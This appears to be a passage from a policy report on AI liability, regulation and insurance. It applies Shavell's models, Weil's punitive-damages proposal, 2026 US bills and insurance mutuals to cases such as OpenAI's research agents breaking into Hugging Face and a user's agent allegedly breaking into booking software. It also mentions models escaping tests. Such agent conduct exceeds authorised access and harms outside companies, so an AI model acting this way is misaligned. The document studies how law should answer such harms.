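A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, might have helped with these cases. It covered claims that depend on fault, such as negligence, and would have given victims, including companies, better access to evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases courts would also have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the AI system to produce the harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so victims whose claims fall outside the product rules depend on each country's ordinary law.

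The proposal was fairly modest. In *Can there be responsible AI without AI liability?*, Noto La Diega and Bezerra (2024) thought it too weak because victims would still have had to prove fault, which is hard when a system behaves unpredictably. They favoured moving towards strict liability. Hugging Face might also have had no special right under it to OpenAI's records, if a research agent didn't count as a high-risk system.

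The break-in revived the argument over AI liability rules. In a European Parliament debate on 22 October 2026, a commissioner said that national governments had been reluctant to pass the proposal and that existing laws already covered some aspects of liability (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). The Italian MEP Brando Benifei objects that fines under the AI Act can punish a company without compensating its victims. The Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak wants a new law that also covers testing and development, while centre-right members say the AI Act is enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Benifei is right about compensation, because a fine paid to a public authority does not pay for repairs to a victim's servers.

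### What public bodies can do

Regulators have a big advantage over victims because they can demand documents before anyone has proved a case. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

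The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. To prove deception, it would need to show that a company misled consumers about something that mattered to them. If a company's published safety policy said it monitored its agents and it didn't, the FTC could use that policy as evidence against it. To prove unfairness, the FTC would need to show a substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition didn't outweigh. The July break-in doesn't fit the unfairness test well, because Hugging Face is a business and its users lost little.

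More than a dozen state attorneys general have also asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the break-in, Axios reports. The request may signal scrutiny under consumer protection, privacy or computer-crime laws, though it isn't an accusation. It could also help private claimants, since logs that OpenAI keeps for the states may still exist if a victim later sues. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, explains that the European Commission has sent AI companies requests for information about their safety practices.

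### Dividing the bill

OpenAI designed, trained, deployed and used the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so there was one obvious company to sue. Usually there are several possible defendants. In an Australian case described by Axios, a man wanted a place in a full fitness class. His AI agent allegedly broke into the booking software and removed another customer to make room for him. The person who lost the place might blame the user, the company that sold the agent or the developer of the model behind it.

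Hilbert proposes dividing liability among the parties involved in an AI system according to the decisions each made. Designers choose what a system optimises for, and developers choose its training data and feedback. Deployers choose its audience, instructions and safeguards, and users choose what to ask. Whoever supervises the system afterwards has a continuing duty to notice harm and correct it. A court would ask whether each party made a relevant decision, whether that decision caused a foreseeable harm, and what share of the responsibility the party should bear.

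Hilbert compares a model to a die. The manufacturer chooses the number of sides and how to weight them, but not which number comes up on a given roll. Likewise, a developer is responsible for making some kinds of answer more likely than others, though it doesn't choose a chatbot's exact words. On this view, a user who deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards takes on more of the responsibility. Adam Raine's alleged breach of OpenAI's terms would matter much less if the safeguards were inadequate.

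This is a sensible way to divide liability among companies whose roles are known. But as Hilbert acknowledges, victims often can't tell who contributed what. The person who lost the fitness class can't see whether the model learned during training to ignore restrictions, whether the seller removed a safeguard, or exactly what the user typed. Open models make this harder, because the developer may not know who is running a copy.

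Suppose the booking company spends $100,000 on repairs, and a court holds the developer 50% responsible, the seller 30% and the user 20%. If each owes only its own share and the user has no money, the company recovers $80,000. Under *joint and several liability*, it can collect the full $100,000 from the developer, which must then seek the other shares from the seller and user. The new EU Directive applies this rule when more than one business is liable for the same damage. This rule resembles Kiener's view that each contributor to a harm may have to answer for all of it.

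Joint and several liability still requires the victim to prove that at least one party is liable. Hilbert therefore suggests borrowing from American law on polluted land, which makes the contributors liable and leaves each to prove that its share was smaller. Another option is to presume a defect when a system causes a foreseeable kind of harm, unless the company shows that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk.

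Both rules could be hard on a business that played a small part, such as a cloud provider that only rented out the computers. But that business would at least have contracts and logs to show what it did, while the victim may know only that an agent got in.

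## Can liability after harm replace duties owed beforehand?

In September 2026, senior figures around President Trump argued that existing liability law would make AI companies careful enough without new safety rules. According to *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers* (Pringle, 2026), Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the companies wanted a "liability shield" and that the government would refuse to give them one. He held OpenAI's management responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face and said that AI companies "can slow down any time they want to".

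David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March, told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop demanding an approval process that would replace product liability. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks thinks liability and market pressure already discipline the companies. Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down and suggested that legally binding safety standards would need the US government's support. OpenAI's Sam Altman also wants governments to put guardrails on AI.

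Bessent and Sacks have a good argument against giving companies immunity from lawsuits, but it isn't an argument against making them test their models before release. A company can be required to test its models and still be liable for the harm they cause. American drug companies have to test a medicine before they sell it, and patients can still sue if it harms them. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, agrees that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, but denies that this makes regulation unnecessary.

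Constantin compares Sacks's position with the EU's new product liability rules. The comparison is limited because the EU also has the AI Act, which imposes duties before anyone is hurt.

It is also unclear how much of a threat American liability law poses to AI companies. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, who says it is unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm. The Trump administration's push in November to limit regulatory liability weakens the threat further.

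### Shavell's four considerations

The economist Steven Shavell gave the standard analysis of this choice in the 1980s. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations:

1. whether the companies or the government know more about the risk;
2. whether a company could pay for all the harm it might do;
3. whether it might escape being sued;
4. how much each system costs to run.

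Differences in knowledge usually favour liability over duties set in advance. A developer knows its own models better than a regulator does, so under liability it can match its precautions to their dangers. A regulator that sets one standard for everyone will demand too much from the safest companies and too little from the most dangerous.

But a government may know things that a developer doesn't. AISI tests several companies' models, and intelligence agencies may know which weapons a hostile group is trying to build. If a developer wrongly thinks its model is harmless, the threat of a lawsuit won't make it careful. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows that regulation can correct for companies underestimating a danger.

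Liability compensates victims only if the developer can pay, which is a reason to use liability for small harms and regulation for very large ones. Any big AI developer could compensate a company for a hacked booking system, but none could compensate everyone affected by an engineered pandemic, and no one would be alive to bring a claim if AI caused human extinction.

Companies can avoid being sued when victims can't trace a harm to its source, or when each of many victims loses only a little. Both can happen with AI. Some of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into hadn't noticed, and a scam that costs a million people $20 each might not lead any of them to hire a lawyer. These problems favour regulation, though a conspicuous disaster involving a known model would probably lead to many lawsuits.

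Liability is generally cheaper than regulation, because courts examine a company's conduct only after something has gone wrong. Shavell (2012) adds that courts can therefore examine each case in more detail than a regulator would. This advantage is smaller for frontier AI because few companies build the most capable models. A regulator that cost $100 million a year would save as much as it spent if it prevented one $200 billion disaster every 2,000 years, though its rules would also impose costs on the companies.

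Shavell thought it sensible that society relies on lawsuits to control most everyday accidents and on regulation to directly constrain serious hazards to health and the environment. Frontier AI can cause both kinds of harm, so liability could be enough for some of its risks and badly inadequate for others.

### A precaution that liability would not buy

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $200 billion disaster, and a $300 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would cut society's expected loss from $2 billion to $1 billion, so it is well worth its price. But the firm that has to pay for it has only $20 billion to lose. Such a firm is *judgment-proof*, meaning it can't pay the full damages a court could award and so has less reason to prevent the disaster.

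| | Expected loss without the precaution | Expected loss with it | Gain from the precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society | $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Firm that is certain to be sued | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Firm with an even chance of escaping suit | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |

In neither case does the firm gain enough to justify spending $300 million, so if it cares only about money it skips the precaution.

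In Shavell's model, *x* is spending on care, *p(x)* is the resulting chance of an accident and *h* is the harm. The socially best level of care minimises *x + p(x)h*. A firm with assets *y* and a chance *q* of being sued instead minimises *x + p(x)q* × min(*h*, *y*), where "min" means the smaller of the two. In the bottom row of the table, the firm acts as if a $200 billion disaster would cost only $10 billion.

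Courts can sometimes raise damages to make up for the chance that an injurer won't be sued. If half of all injurers avoid being sued, doubling the damages for the other half restores the incentive to take care. But this doesn't help if the firm can't pay the higher damages. A firm with $20 billion loses the same amount whether a court orders it to pay $200 billion or $400 billion.

The table assumes strict liability. Under negligence, taking the precaution could free the firm from liability altogether. It would save the full $200 million, or $100 million if it had an even chance of escaping suit, but both are less than the precaution's $300 million cost. A firm certain to be sued would need at least $30 billion at stake for the precaution to be worthwhile, compared with $60 billion under strict liability. Negligence can therefore give a judgment-proof firm a stronger incentive, but only if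 the firm expects a court to require that particular precaution.

One objection is that companies fear more than damages. They could lose customers and staff, and their executives would have to live through the disaster too. Sacks has this market pressure in mind, and it probably does make companies more careful with their own customers. But Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that markets discipline companies much less for catastrophes that mainly hurt outsiders. Trout also lists pressures towards carelessness, including the race for market share, overconfident founders and the hope of a government bailout.

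The example also doesn't fit the richest technology companies. A company that could lose $200 billion, and was certain to be sued, would have the right incentive to take this precaution. But it would face the same problem as the smaller firm if the disaster cost several trillion dollars.

### Using liability and regulation together

In Shavell's model, combining regulation with liability is often best. Regulation sets a minimum that every company must meet, and liability gives the more dangerous companies a reason to do more. The minimum can then be lower than if regulation were used alone. But if companies have very little to lose compared with the harm, or victims rarely sue, liability adds nothing to a well-chosen standard. This seems to apply to the worst AI disasters.

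*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) gives a different reason for combining liability with regulation, which applies even if companies can pay and victims always sue. A company often doesn't know how much care a court will later demand. The 1987 working paper behind the article shows that great uncertainty makes companies take too little care, because each extra precaution only slightly reduces the chance of being found negligent. A little uncertainty can make them take too much, because doing slightly more than the law probably requires can make a company almost safe from a lawsuit.

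When companies are very unsure how much care a court will demand, a minimum standard helps by ruling out the lowest levels. Suppose a company thinks a court is equally likely to demand any level of care from 1 to 10. If it chooses level 5, it has a 50% chance of being found negligent, and each further step reduces that chance by 10 percentage points. Now suppose a regulator requires at least level 3, and the company concludes that no court will accept less. Its chance of being found negligent at level 5 rises to 62.5%, and each further step reduces it by 12.5 points. The company therefore has more reason to go beyond the minimum. This is why Kolstad and colleagues would set the minimum below the ideal level of care.

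The 1987 paper uses genetic engineering as an example of a technology whose legal standard was very uncertain. The standard for AI is similarly uncertain now, because courts have hardly begun to decide what counts as reasonable care in testing an agent. If a rule required hacking tests to run with no route to the internet, developers would still have to work out other precautions, but they would know that a court was unlikely to accept less than the rule required.

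There are several objections to these models:

- Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, found that the argument of Kolstad and colleagues needs an extra assumption, though a mild one.
- Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objects that regulation alone could produce the ideal level of care in their model, so it doesn't explain why anyone should use liability at all.
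- Schmitz also shows that Shavell's case for combining the two fails if all injurers are equally rich and courts raise damages to make up for those who escape suit.
- By the reasoning of Kolstad and colleagues themselves, a minimum standard does harm if fear of lawsuits already makes companies too cautious.

Schmitz argues that combining liability and regulation can still be best when some injurers are much richer than others. Regulation controls those with little to lose, while liability makes richer ones do more to prevent harm. This fits AI quite well, since developers range from start-ups to Google. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* reaches a similar conclusion for harms such as death, which money can't fully compensate.

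The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer defend something closer to what Sacks opposes. They argue that replacing lawsuits with regulation can be efficient when an activity's benefits to society exceed the harm that too few precautions could cause. Courts make mistakes, and the fear of an undeserved verdict could stop a company from doing something valuable. This argument might justify protecting an approved medical chatbot from lawsuits, but it is much weaker for a model that could cause a catastrophe, because the expected harm may exceed the benefits.

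### Weil's proposal to charge for disasters in advance

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil accepts that courts can't collect compensation after a catastrophe, but thinks they could make companies pay for the risk beforehand. He proposes that courts award punitive damages, which are payments on top of compensation, in cases over smaller harms connected to a much larger danger.

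In the example above, the firm could pay only $20 billion of a $200 billion disaster. At a 1% chance, the other $180 billion is an expected loss of $1.8 billion that the firm can ignore. Suppose the same flaw is also expected to cause ten smaller incidents, each doing $5 million of damage. A court could add $180 million in punitive damages to each award. If the precaution halved the number of incidents as well as the chance of disaster, it would save the firm $900 million in punitive damages on top of the original $100 million. The firm's gain would then match society's $1 billion, so the firm would take the precaution.

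This solution depends on the court's estimate of the risk. If the court put the chance of disaster at 0.1% instead of 1%, the punitive damages would be only $18 million per incident. The firm would save $190 million in total and skip the precaution. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) objects that such awards would be a noisy signal, so they might not make companies more careful.

The same paper says the proposal would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages and might violate the US Constitution's guarantee of due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards would be constitutional if the punitive part was at least ten times the compensation. In the example, the punitive part is 36 times the compensation. Weil replies to critics in a commentary for LawAI, a legal research institute, that lawmakers or courts could change the doctrine. They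 could, but a company deciding what to do now has little reason to fear a rule that no court has adopted.

A company might also prevent the small incidents without reducing the chance of disaster, for example by blocking the particular actions that had led to lawsuits and leaving the underlying flaw alone. Weil acknowledges this problem in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* and proposes basing the punitive damages largely on how far preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. That would fix the incentive if courts could measure the connection, but AI researchers themselves disagree about it. The proposal could also make companies much less willing to report incidents, since each report might lead to an enormous award.

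In another post for LawAI, Weil concedes that some disasters may come without any smaller incidents beforehand, leaving no case in which to award punitive damages. Weil also concedes there that liability doesn't deal well with races between companies. If one laboratory's progress leads its competitors to cut corners, the competitors' victims can't reasonably sue the laboratory that was ahead. By February 2026, according to Harvard College (2026), Weil's framework also included strict liability and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

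### How past lawsuits can warn a board

Liability can affect a company before it has harmed anyone if its directors learn from lawsuits against others. Petrin calls this an "outside in" dynamic. Directors have to make sure their company has adequate safeguards from the moment it deploys AI, and court decisions about other companies' failures help show what counts as adequate. If a jury found a chatbot defective because it kept talking to a suicidal teenager, another chatbot company's board would have good reason to ask whether its product did the same.

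There are few verdicts so far, and Petrin notes that courts have said very little about how directors' duties apply to AI. But boards don't have to wait for a verdict. After the Hugging Face break-in, a director of any company that runs hacking tests would find it hard to claim that nobody had warned them.

This mechanism works best for harms that happen repeatedly. It gives a board little warning of an unprecedented disaster, and directors may still decide that a $300 million precaution isn't in the company's financial interest.

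### What the 2026 proposals rely on

Three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were before members of the US Congress on 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law, but each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that it would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and let independent evaluators routinely review the models. The table compares the four proposals, treating public release as the act.

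| Proposal | Distinctive features | Stage it mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations and a power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards | Before release |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before a company can release an advanced model | Before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | All three stages |
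| Anthropic's draft | Compulsory testing and regular outside review, with a power to block a release in extreme cases | Before release, with some checking afterwards |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the combination Shavell recommends. Its liability rule could help a company in Hugging Face's position, and its evaluators could look for dangers that a judgment-proof developer has too little reason to fix. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Trahan uses two bills, leaving liability to her CLAIM Act.

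The MONITOR Act emphasizes a decision before release. That decision could force the firm in the example to take its $300 million precaution, whatever its finances. But a rule that required approval only before release would not have stopped OpenAI from testing the research model that attacked Hugging Face.

Ghaffary reports that Anthropic's draft would let the government block a release only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or AI escaping human control. The government would have to prove the risk to a court, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). A 1% chance of a $200 billion disaster might not count as imminent, even though the expected loss is $2 billion. The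 government could then be unable to block the model in the kind of case where the threat of liability is too weak to make the developer careful.

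## What does insurance cover, and when does it act?

Liability costs a company money only after it has harmed someone, but the company pays for liability insurance every year. An insurer that charges careful companies less than careless ones gives companies a reason to take precautions long before anyone sues. Insurance can also provide money for victims when the company has too little to compensate them. Both effects depend on what the policy covers and how much the insurer knows about the company.

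### One policy from start to finish

In the Australian fitness-class case, a man's AI agent allegedly broke into booking software. Suppose the company that sold him the agent has liability insurance, which covers what the company legally owes other people. The company pays the first $50,000 of a claim itself (the *deductible*), and the policy has a limit of $5 million per claim. The act behind any claim would be the agent's alleged break-in.

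Before the break-in, the insurer decides whether to offer cover, sets the price (the *premium*) and attaches conditions. It might require the seller to keep logs and to stop its agents from using other people's passwords. Some insurers now examine a company's AI systems and how it manages them before agreeing to cover it, according to the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank.

While the agents are running, the seller usually has to report incidents to the insurer promptly. The insurer may have a right to inspect, and it can raise the premium or refuse to renew the policy if it finds problems.

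After the break-in, the booking company demands $100,000 for repairs. The insurer typically provides lawyers, and if the seller is liable, it pays the $50,000 above the deductible. But suppose the same flaw let agents into 50 companies, each of which lost $200,000. Trout explains that a per-claim limit applies to the underlying error, however many lawsuits follow from it. The insurer would pay at most $5 million of the $10 million in total losses, and the seller would have to pay the rest.

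The insurer owes most of its duties to the seller, not to the booking company. If the seller broke a condition by failing to keep logs, the insurer may refuse to pay, and the booking company could lose its compensation because of a contract it never signed. Under British law on compulsory motor insurance, an insurer often has to pay an injured third party even if the driver broke the policy's terms, but no similar general rule protects victims of AI agents.

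### Whose losses?

Liability insurance is *third-party* cover. A company can also buy *first-party* cover for its own losses, and one AI failure may involve both. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) describes four scenarios from a report by the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM. AXA XL says the scenarios involve different policies but doesn't say which policy would pay for each. The table separates the losses by who suffers them.

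| Scenario | The firm's own losses | What it might owe others |
|---|---|---|
| A fraudster uses a deepfake to get a payment | The stolen money | Usually nothing, unless the money belonged to clients |
| An AI-related data breach | Investigation and repairs | Compensation to people whose data leaked |
| A defective AI output harms someone else | The cost of correcting the work | The other person's losses |
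| An important AI provider has an outage | Lost sales | Penalties for missing deadlines |

If Hugging Face had first-party cyber insurance, it could have claimed the cost of rebuilding its servers without proving that OpenAI was careless. Its insurer could then generally have tried to recover the money from OpenAI. OpenAI's liability insurance would pay only if OpenAI owed Hugging Face compensation.

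First-party cover therefore pays victims faster. But if the victims' insurer never recovers the money from the developer, victims pay for the developer's mistakes through their premiums, and the developer has no added reason to prevent them. To make AI developers more careful, insurance has to be mainly third-party cover.

### Moral hazard

Insured companies may take less care because someone else will pay for their mistakes. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Suppose the seller has a 10% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss, and a $30,000 precaution would halve that chance. Without insurance, the precaution saves the seller an average of $50,000 a year, so it is worth buying. With full insurance at a fixed premium, the precaution saves the seller nothing.

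A deductible restores some of the incentive, but a $50,000 deductible makes the precaution worth only $2,500 a year to the seller. To make the precaution worthwhile for the seller, the deductible would have to be at least $600,000, which would defeat much of the purpose of insurance. A better option would be for the insurer to take $50,000 off the premium of any seller that adopts the precaution, which would give the seller a net gain of $20,000.

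That discount works only if the insurer can check that the precaution is in place. Allen (2026) argues in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper for CSIS, that insurers can't see their clients' models or controls and so can't price moral hazard. A company could promise to monitor its agents, get the discount and then leave the alerts unread.

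### When do insurers make companies safer?

Insurers clearly spread losses among their customers. The claim that they also reduce the total amount of harm, which legal scholars call *regulation by insurance*, is much more controversial. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout argues that insurers reduce harm only if companies are already too careless for reasons that insurers can correct, and if the insurers' efforts then outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates.

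Trout finds more potential for insurers in accidents that hurt outsiders, because markets do less to prevent them. An example would be a model escaping during a test and committing crimes against strangers.

Insurers might also increase spending on safety research. If one developer pays for research that makes every developer's agents easier to contain, its competitors benefit without paying, so each company tends to spend too little. An insurer that covered several developers could fund the research and save money whenever it prevented a claim from any of them. American car insurers already do something similar. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that they fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars, because they have to pay the claims after crashes.

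A survey that Trout cites offers weak evidence that AI developers neglect the worst risks. In it, 70% of machine learning experts thought safety research should have a higher priority. Fewer said it should be prioritized "much more" when the examples of safety research included more frequent, less serious problems such as biased decisions. Trout infers that catastrophic risks are particularly neglected. That may be right, but the change in answers was small and the questions were worded differently.

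Insurers don't always improve safety, even when there is room to do so. Trout acknowledges cases in which they underpriced policies to win customers, encouraged box-ticking, or helped policyholders avoid liability by hiding information. Hiding information would be especially harmful in AI, because other developers need to learn from incidents.

Trout concludes that a general requirement for AI companies to buy insurance would be a poor policy. Existing insurance already covers many of the smaller losses, which companies also have other reasons to prevent. He would require only a few major developers to buy cover for catastrophes, ideally from one specialised insurer. Without competitors, that insurer would have less reason to relax its standards, but also little commercial pressure to keep its premiums fair.

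### Insurers are backing away

The insurance market is mostly moving away from covering AI risk. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked American state regulators to let them exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies. The regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, and some exclusions took effect as early as January 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

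Some exclusions are very broad. The newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence reports that one from W.R. Berkley removes cover for any claim arising from the use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity". It applies to several kinds of policy, including professional liability and the insurance that protects directors. An accountant whose policy has this exclusion might lose cover for a mistake because a supplier's software had used AI.

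An insurer with permission to use an exclusion may not use it. AIG also filed AI exclusions but told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" them immediately, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Counting filings therefore overstates how much cover insurers have removed so far.

For *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, read insurers' filings and found that most of the market hadn't declared a position on AI losses. RAND identified these insurers by elimination, as Hinton (2026) notes in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, so some of them could have a position they have never put in a filing.

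Silent cover, where a policy doesn't mention AI, can be good for policyholders, at least at first. Trout writes that insurance brokers expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far, and courts tend to interpret ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour. But an insurer that hasn't thought about AI won't have priced the risk or attached conditions to it, so silent cover may pay after harm without encouraging precautions beforehand. An exclusion neither pays nor encourages precautions, though a company that knows it is uninsured has no moral hazard.

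*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* recommends that insurers instead cover AI explicitly and make good risk management a condition of full cover. A few insurers have started selling dedicated AI policies. Others add AI to existing policies, with a lower payout limit for it. According to Allen, cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature. If AI insurance takes as long, it will have little influence on the models companies are building now.

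### Which losses can insurers price?

Insurers normally estimate future losses from past ones. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026), a study of 713 AI incidents and 249 lawsuits, shows that many kinds of AI loss have little history. It reports that harm has mostly appeared first in deepfakes and copyright disputes, while businesses that only deploy AI rarely appear in the data.

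Insurers can probably estimate some deepfake losses, because they already insure companies against payment fraud and have records of those claims. But this is first-party insurance, which covers the victim's own losses, so insurers can learn little from the claims about whether the developer of the deepfake software would be liable.

Copyright disputes at least have identifiable claimants and public court records, but their costs vary enormously. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one case, the largest copyright settlement in history, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026). If 248 other cases cost $1 million each, that settlement would account for about 86% of the total, and an insurer that left it out of its calculations would charge about a seventh of what it needed to cover these claims.

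The shortage of claims against deployers doesn't prove that deploying AI is safe. Allianz, a large insurer, says that businesses rank AI as their second biggest risk, but that AI isn't among the top 20 categories of insurance claims. Hinton (2026) explains in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* that insurers often record AI losses under other labels, such as cyber or product liability. Employees also use AI tools without approval, so AI's contribution to a loss may go unnoticed.

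Other counts have produced different results. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found more than 700 American lawsuits related to generative AI between 2020 and 2025, of which only 11.2% concerned copyright infringement. It also concluded that businesses using other companies' AI tools bear most of the risk, as Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports. The studies evidently counted different things, so an insurer could set quite different premiums depending on which one it used.

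Catastrophes are much harder to price. Suppose no AI accident causes a $1 billion loss in five years. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be between zero and about 0.6 a year. The fair price for covering every such accident could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to about $600 million a year. Reports of near misses could narrow that range, but insurers would also need to know how often a near miss turns into a disaster.

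### How large a loss can insurers cover?

Trout estimates that the largest individual policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, cover a few billion dollars. A company might get at most $20 billion of coverage by combining several policies. He therefore uses the main AI developers' finances in mid-2025 to assess whether a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt each of them.

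Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, but smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. Trout was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which had little cash but might have raised more from investors.

Anthropic's finances have changed a great deal since then. In October 2026 it published an S-1, the document American companies file before first selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as showing $131 billion on hand, so a $20 billion award would take about 15% of that. But Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. If a disaster put it out of business, victims might have to compete with its suppliers for whatever money was left.

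Trout concludes that insurance could make AI companies safer mainly for reasons other than their inability to pay. He suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. This is plausible, but it also counts against relying on premiums. Founders who would ignore the loss of $20 billion are unlikely to change course to save a small percentage of it each year. Insurance would have to influence them mainly through inspections and conditions.

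The test also depends on how large a loss insurers can handle, not on how much damage AI could do. In the earlier example, a firm with $20 billion in assets had a 1% chance of causing a $200 billion disaster and could halve that chance by spending $300 million. Suppose the law made this firm buy $20 billion of cover, and the insurer priced the risk perfectly. The precaution would save the firm $100 million in premiums and $100 million in its own expected losses, but this total is still $100 million less than the precaution costs.

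Anthropic says that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole industry (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warns that insurers may lack the expertise to cover such an incident (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*) and that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

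Companies have a legal incentive to mention every serious risk in these filings, because investors can sue over omissions, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. It is better evidence of the limits of Anthropic's insurance, since it is consistent with Trout's estimate and Anthropic would rather tell investors that it was fully covered.

Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance didn't fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a much smaller loss than a worst-case disaster would cause. The filing also discloses uncapped indemnities, which make Anthropic something like an insurer of its customers. Many of them could claim at once if the same model failed them all.

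### An insurer owned by AI companies

A *mutual* is an insurer owned by its policyholders. Benjamin Franklin founded one in Philadelphia in 1752, when the city's closely packed wooden houses often burned down. According to *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, the mutual spread knowledge about preventing fires and encouraged people to build with brick, as well as paying for the damage.

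In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), a Lawfare article, the same three writers propose a mutual for frontier AI companies. It would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents and pay for shared safety research. They argue that courts are too slow and badly equipped to do this, and that lawyers settle most lawsuits without an expert investigation into what went wrong.

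Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Trout all have a financial or professional interest in AI insurance. Kvist and Dattani co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells it. Trout is a research fellow there, as he discloses in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), though he did his earlier research before joining and without the company's money. These interests don't make the proposal wrong, but its supporters are likely to be optimistic about what insurers can do.

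A mutual could deal with the information problem that Allen describes. Engineers from one AI company would know what to look for at another, and they would have a reason to look carefully because their own company would help pay for an accident there. If OpenAI had belonged to a mutual in July 2026, reviewers from other members could have challenged its decision to restart the hacking test.

Careful companies may not want to join, since they would be sharing the cost of other companies' carelessness. Trout's paper therefore favours making insurance compulsory. It also proposes banning the *pure captive*, an insurer that one company owns and uses to insure only itself, because the company would still bear all its own risk.

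Another way to get companies to join a mutual is to make them liable for one another. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a scheme in which AI firms would share the cost of certain harms that the responsible firm couldn't pay for. If one of five firms left $20 billion unpaid and the others split it equally, each would owe $5 billion. This would give the firms a good reason to monitor each other, and they might set up a mutual without being legally required to. Many of the largest American law firms already insure themselves through mutuals, even though they compete for clients.

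A mutual would still be a group of companies judging themselves. Its members might agree on weak standards that suit them all, hide embarrassing findings, or use strict standards to keep out a new competitor. Each member would want the others to be careful, but none would have the same reason to worry about losses above the mutual's limit. Outsiders would need some say in the standards and access to the results of the mutual's investigations.

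### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear power combines shared insurance with inspections by other operators. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, the operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private liability insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all such reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. With roughly 95 reactors, the two layers total about $16 billion.

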